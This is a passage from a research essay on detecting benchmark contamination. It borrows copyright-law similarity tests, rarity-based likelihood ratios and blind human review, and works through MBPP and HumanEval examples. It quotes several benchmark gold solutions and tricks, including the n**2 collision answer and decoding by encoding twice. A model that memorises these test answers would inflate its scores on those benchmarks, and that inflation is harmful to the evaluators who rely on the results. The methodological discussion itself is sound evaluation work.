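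The researchers prove that a developer can limit the plaintiff's success in both games with differential privacy, a way of training that restricts how much any few examples can affect the model. In the access game, the limit is

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

where a smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a method with a 1% false positive rate can detect access at most 2.7% of the time. They also tried the framework on image generators and language models.

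For an evaluator, the access game amounts to contamination detection. The similarity game is useful because it makes the plaintiff's prior information explicit. If she already has the whole work, she can "reconstruct" it without the model. OpenAI's audit had a milder version of this problem, since GPT-5 could reveal parts of a task while questioning the other models. But the similarity game does not compare the model with one that never saw the work, so a plaintiff could recover a standard one-line solution from any capable model. Saha and colleagues also leave users to choose the measure of closeness, so the framework does not specify what to filter.

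None of these researchers designed their method for benchmark answers, and nobody appears to have published a full three-step test of them. Some doubt that anyone can compute legal similarity. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that no simple formula can capture the standard across different kinds of work. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang et al., 2025) adds that judges disagree about which elements are expressive and apply the tests inconsistently. These are serious objections to automating court decisions, but they matter less to an evaluator, who can ask what a model would have written without the leak instead of what copyright protects.

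### A uniqueness check and a sum of squares

Riddell and colleagues print two matches between MBPP gold solutions and code in the Stack, and these show what the three steps can add to a similarity score. Both matches are between a gold solution and a training file, so they concern exposure, but an evaluator would treat a model's answer the same way.

One task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Line by line, the programs are:

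| Gold solution | Code in the Stack |
|---|---|
| `def test_distinct(data):` | `def is_simple(graph):` |
| `if len(data) == len(set(data)):` | `if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):` |
| `return True` | `return 1.0` |
| `else:` | `else:` |
| `return False;` | `return 0.0` |

Dolos scores this pair at 93 out of 100, and the text similarity is 79.

**Abstraction.** The gold solution's purpose is to report whether a list has duplicates. Its method is to turn the list into a set, which drops duplicates, and check whether the length has changed. The layout of the `if` and `else`, the returned values and the names are at a lower level of abstraction.

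**Filtration.** The task dictates the purpose. The method is the usual short way to check for duplicates in Python, so efficiency and common practice explain it. The `if` and `else` are harder to explain this way, because the programmer could have just written `return len(data) == len(set(data))`. But many people, especially beginners, write the longer form.

**Comparison.** The remaining elements are mostly different. The names don't match, one program returns true or false while the other returns numbers, and only the gold solution has a stray semicolon. The name `is_simple` also suggests a different purpose, since a simple graph in mathematics has no repeated edges. The shared `if` and `else` are too common to outweigh these differences, so there is no good reason to think either program came from the other.

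The other task asks for the fewest square numbers that add up to n. For 12, the answer is three, because 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The gold function, `get_Min_Squares`, tries each square up to n, calls itself on what is left, and keeps the best result. The Stack contains a function called `getMinSquares` that does the same, but nearly all of it is commented out. The text similarity is 91, but the Dolos score is 0 because Dolos ignores comments.

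A court would filter out the purpose and the general method here as well. Several details survive, because the programmer could easily have written them differently:

| Detail in both programs | An equally natural choice |
|---|---|
| Returns n at once if n is 3 or less | Treat only 0 as a special case |
| Starts with n as the best answer so far | Start with infinity |
| Loops towards n and stops when a square is too large | Loop only as far as the square root of n |
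| Puts the next step in an `else` after the `break` | Leave out the `else`, which does nothing there |
| Uses the names `res` and `temp` | Use `best` and `square` |

Even if half of all programmers would make each choice, only 1 in 32 would make all five if the choices were independent. The choices probably aren't independent, because people who learned from the same teacher or website share habits. Still, the function names also match except for the underscores, and the programs otherwise differ in little but semicolons and comment marks. Copying or a common source, such as a tutorial, is much more likely than coincidence.

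The common source would matter in court, but it hardly affects whether a benchmark is contaminated. Language models are trained on comments just as they are on other text, so a model trained on this file was exposed to the solution, regardless of who wrote it first.

The three steps therefore reverse Dolos's ranking of the pairs. Text similarity ranks them correctly, but a threshold might not separate them. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared ChatGPT's code with code under copyleft licences and found that most cases above 0.7 similarity were suspicious, while only a few below it were. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, but a cutoff of 70 on Riddell and colleagues' scale would flag both pairs. Reading the code takes a few minutes and shows why only one of them should count.

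### Which legal filters suit an evaluator

These examples were easy because the legal filters mostly removed elements that were also poor evidence of copying. That is not always so:

| What a court filters out | Should an evaluator filter it out too? |
|---|---|
| Elements dictated by efficiency | Yes, because people working separately would choose them too |
| Names and formats required from outside | Yes, if the model could see the requirement |
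| Common programming practice | Yes |
| Public domain code | No, because a leaked solution is just as misleading if nobody owns it |
| Facts | Only if the model could easily have found or worked them out |
| Ideas and algorithms | Only if an equally able solver would probably think of them |

The condition on outside requirements matters when tests are hidden. If a task description specifies a parameter called `edit_only`, finding that name in the answer isn't evidence of contamination. In OpenAI's example, only the hidden tests explicitly required the name, so an evaluator should keep it as evidence. A court would probably treat the name as a compatibility requirement whether it appeared in the description or only in the hidden tests.

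The minimum-squares function calls itself repeatedly for the same remainders, and storing the results would make it much faster, so efficiency doesn't explain why someone would write it this way. A court would still exclude the method from the comparison because it is an algorithm, but an evaluator could treat the choice of a slow method as weak evidence of copying.

The test also assumes that the earlier work is known, and this assumption transfers badly to benchmarks. In court, the plaintiff supplies the program she says was copied. But a gold solution is only one of many correct answers, as Riddell and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may have memorised a different one from a blog. Its answer might then share nothing distinctive with the gold solution. An evaluator who suspects this has to search for other published solutions and compare the model's answer with those too.

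Courts also give limited guidance on whether copying actually occurred, which is the question that matters most to an evaluator. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* found that courts typically spend little time on it.

### Leaked ideas

The three-step test suits benchmark answers least in how it treats ideas. A court filters ideas out because anyone may use them, but a leaked idea may be what a model needs to solve a problem.

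One HumanEval problem describes n cars driving from left to right and another n driving from right to left on the same road. The cars pass through each other undamaged, and the function has to return the number of collisions. The gold solution is `return n**2`, because each car meets all n cars coming the other way. A solver who knows this has almost nothing left to write. Under the legal test, the idea is unprotected and the code merges with it, so the court would have nothing to compare, even though leaking the idea would leak the whole answer.

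A leaked idea can also leave no matching text. Another HumanEval problem asks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The gold solution checks that the number is even and at least 8. A model that had learned this rule from the gold solution could write `return n > 6 and not n % 2`, which gives the same answers for whole numbers. A model without the rule might search through combinations of numbers. Current models can solve both problems with little or no help, but the same thing can happen with a hard problem whose solution depends on one unexpected step.

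Scheffler and colleagues' measure could count ideas if an evaluator changed the background. They include the unprotected parts of the earlier work in the background, so both programs can use its ideas without getting longer. An evaluator could instead include only what the model had without the leak, such as the task description and general programming knowledge. Access to the gold solution's ideas would then shorten the program that produces the answer.

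However, they might not lower it by much. Trying a million possibilities adds only about 20 bits for the extra running time, because the logarithm of a million to base 2 is about 20. An idea that made this search unnecessary would remove those 20 bits, which is less than three characters of plain text take up. The measure would therefore rate a copied comment far above a copied insight, even if the comment did nothing and the insight made the difference between failing and passing.

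### The case for keeping memorisation and copyright apart

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) argues that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for copyright infringement. A model may memorise a phone number, which copyright doesn't protect. It could also infringe by drawing a recognisable Super Mario in a new pose, even without reproducing any particular image from its training data. The researchers oppose treating every successful extraction of training data as a sign of infringement.

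If memorisation is a poor guide to infringement, a ruling on infringement can't reliably show whether a model has memorised a test. A court could find no infringement even if a model had memorised every answer letter in a multiple-choice test, because single letters contain no protected expression, but the model's score on that test would still be worthless.

Haviv and colleagues also question what extraction shows. Researchers have extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book, so the researchers supplied part of the information themselves. Wei and colleagues make the related point that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero and could produce any of them with the right prompt. This is true, but a text that needs a very long and specific prompt is much weaker evidence of memorisation than one the model produces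 when given a task ID. An evaluator can address this by reporting what the prompt contained and trying the same prompt on a reference model.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Haviv and colleagues cite, argue that a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it, and a German court has taken a similar position in a case against OpenAI. If they are right, memorisation and infringement are more closely linked than Haviv and colleagues think. That would affect what developers owe to authors, but an evaluator would still need to know whether the memorised material changed the score.

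Legal reasoning is still useful to evaluators when the two subjects are kept separate. Haviv and colleagues propose four questions for judging a model's output: whether it is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the original. An evaluator can drop the requirement that the expression be protected, keep the last question, and use independent baselines to answer it.

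### Filtering by rarity

That question suggests a repair to the legal filter. An evaluator could ignore whether copyright protects an element and count how many independent solvers produce it. Common elements would go, and rare ones would stay, whether they were comments, constants or ideas. If someone who copies always reproduces the element, a match has a likelihood ratio of

1 / share of independent solvers who produce the element

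Haviv and colleagues describe a similar approach to copyright, in which an element is generic if it appears in many works. They point to proposals to estimate this with generative models, on the theory that a model trained on a huge collection reflects what is common in the world. Some of these proposals even treat a model's memorisation of material as a sign that the material is generic. In a benchmark investigation, this approach would have the same weakness as MOSS's limit on appearances, because it would discard a distinctive gold solution that many websites had copied. Frequency on the web is therefore a poor substitute for answers from solvers who have not seen the solution.

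The table applies the filter to four kinds of answer, with invented frequencies:

| Answer | What it shares with the gold solution | Independent solvers who produce it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The correct option | 70 of 100 | 1.4 |
| One-line function | `n % 10` | 90 of 100 | 1.1 |
| Short function with a rare method | Decoding a text by encoding it twice | 8 of 100 | 12.5 |
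| Long patch | An unnecessary helper function with the same name and comment | 0 of 100 | At least about 33 |

After filtering, a correct multiple-choice answer is usually almost no evidence of copying, because most good solvers give the same answer. On a hard question that only 5% of solvers get right, the ratio rises to 20, but the risk of a false accusation also rises, because a model much better than the solvers would get many hard questions right and look like a copier on each of them. The solvers therefore have to be about as able as the model. This matters less when the gold answer is wrong, because a more able model should be less likely to give it.

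The filter works well on ordinary one-line functions. One MBPP task asks for the last digit of a number, and the gold solution returns `n % 10`, the remainder after division by 10. Most programmers would write this, so a match means very little. Riddell and colleagues found that Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to this function and one that returns `b << 1`, which doubles a number, because the two have the same structure. Counting how often solvers write `n % 10` avoids that mistake because the doubling function doesn't contain that expression.

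Even a short function can have a distinctive detail. Another MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, but its gold solution tests `num >= 0`, so it also counts zeros. If independent solvers nearly always write `num > 0`, reproducing the extra equals sign is stronger evidence of copying than reproducing the rest of the function.

The rare method comes from a HumanEval task that supplies a function for moving the first character of each group of three to the end, so "abc" becomes "bca", and asks for a function that reverses this. The gold solution runs the supplied function twice, because three runs restore the original order. A court would filter out this trick as an idea, but the rarity filter keeps it. With a likelihood ratio of 12.5, a match would raise the probability of copying from 10% to 58%.

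But a stronger solver is more likely to notice the trick. If half of equally able solvers used it, the ratio would be only 2 and the probability would rise to just 18%. The evaluator also has to count answers that share a method, not only those that share text, since two programs can use the same trick but be written differently. Dolos can't do this reliably, as it gave a perfect score to this solution and a line that only applied one function to the result of another. Someone has to read the answers and decide which ones use the same method, which means choosing a level of description, as a judge must. For example, "reuses the supplied function" would cover more answers than "runs the supplied function twice".

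A long patch has so many elements that it is likely to contain some rare matches by chance. Suppose a gold patch has 200 details, each of which 1% of independent engineers would produce. An independent patch would then contain two of them on average, so an evaluator who reported only the rarest matches could make almost any patch look copied. Ten matches would be much stronger evidence, with a probability of about 1 in 25,000 if the details were independent. But in practice, one design decision can produce a dozen details. An engineer who adds a helper function also has to name it, pass data to it and call it in the right places. Multiplying the ratios would count that decision many times. It is safer to count the rare details in each independent patch and check whether the model's total is unusual by comparison.

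The evaluator would also need many patches. If none of 100 engineers produces a detail, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, so the table gives a ratio of at least 33 rather than infinity. Supporting a ratio of 1,000 would take about 3,000 engineers. Hiring that many people to fix one bug is impractical, and other models may not be a reliable substitute because they may have trained on the same fix. For long patches, the filter is therefore more practical for choosing which details to examine than for calculating exact probabilities.

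### Blind judging

Applying the rarity filter still requires someone to decide whether two programs share a method or a detail, and that person's existing beliefs may influence the decision. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, tested this with 152 people recruited online. Each person rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 (least) to 7 (most). The researchers told one group that the creator of the later image had not known about the earlier one, and the other that the creator had copied it. They showed both groups the same images and told them to judge only the works themselves.

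The group that heard about copying gave an average rating of 4.61, compared with 4.28 in the other group (p = 0.009). Only two of the eight pairs, both of rugs, showed a significant difference on their own, and the overall result was weaker without them (p = 0.068). Ratings for a pair based on *American Gothic* were nearly the same in both groups. Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people who expect copying may look harder for similarities, or may want to punish the copier. They think the first explanation is more plausible for this experiment because participants heard nothing about the consequences of their ratings.

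In another experiment, the researchers varied how much work had gone into a photograph. According to their summary, people judged a copy to be more similar to the original when the original had taken more work, even though the amount of work has no bearing on how alike two pictures are.

A third of a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect, and experienced programmers comparing code may be less suggestible than members of the public comparing rugs. But most cases that need a human reviewer are borderline, so a small bias can change the verdict. Evaluators also often know which company's model they are investigating and whether other tests have already flagged it.

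Pointing out the similarities might create a bias of its own. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia describe an experiment on whether people find two works substantially similar more often when told of the alleged similarities. They expect this effect. It would be a problem for the three-step test, which directs a reviewer's attention to a list of shared elements.

The evaluator can easily hide the suspicion from the reviewer. The evaluator could show a reviewer the gold solution and 20 answers in random order, 19 from independent solvers and one from the model, and ask which answer is closest to the gold solution. If the model's answer is no closer than the others tend to be, the reviewer should pick it about 5% of the time, or for two or three tasks out of 50. Picking it for 15 of them would be very hard to explain by chance. But the model might simply write more like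 the benchmark's authors than the solvers do, so the choice of solvers matters here too.

The evaluator should also decide which elements are standard before anyone sees the model's answer. Otherwise, reviewers can filter out more or fewer matches to fit the conclusion they already favor.

The experts who reviewed code for LiCoEval did not know where it came from, but every pair they saw had already passed the threshold for striking similarity. If the researchers had mixed in pairs from independent programmers, they could have measured how often the experts wrongly ruled out independent creation.

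Blinding is harder when a model has a recognisable style, because a reviewer may identify its answer from long comments or a neat layout. Reformatting all the answers would hide the layout and lose little evidence, but deleting the comments could remove the best evidence of copying. One reviewer could compare the code without comments while another compares only the comments.
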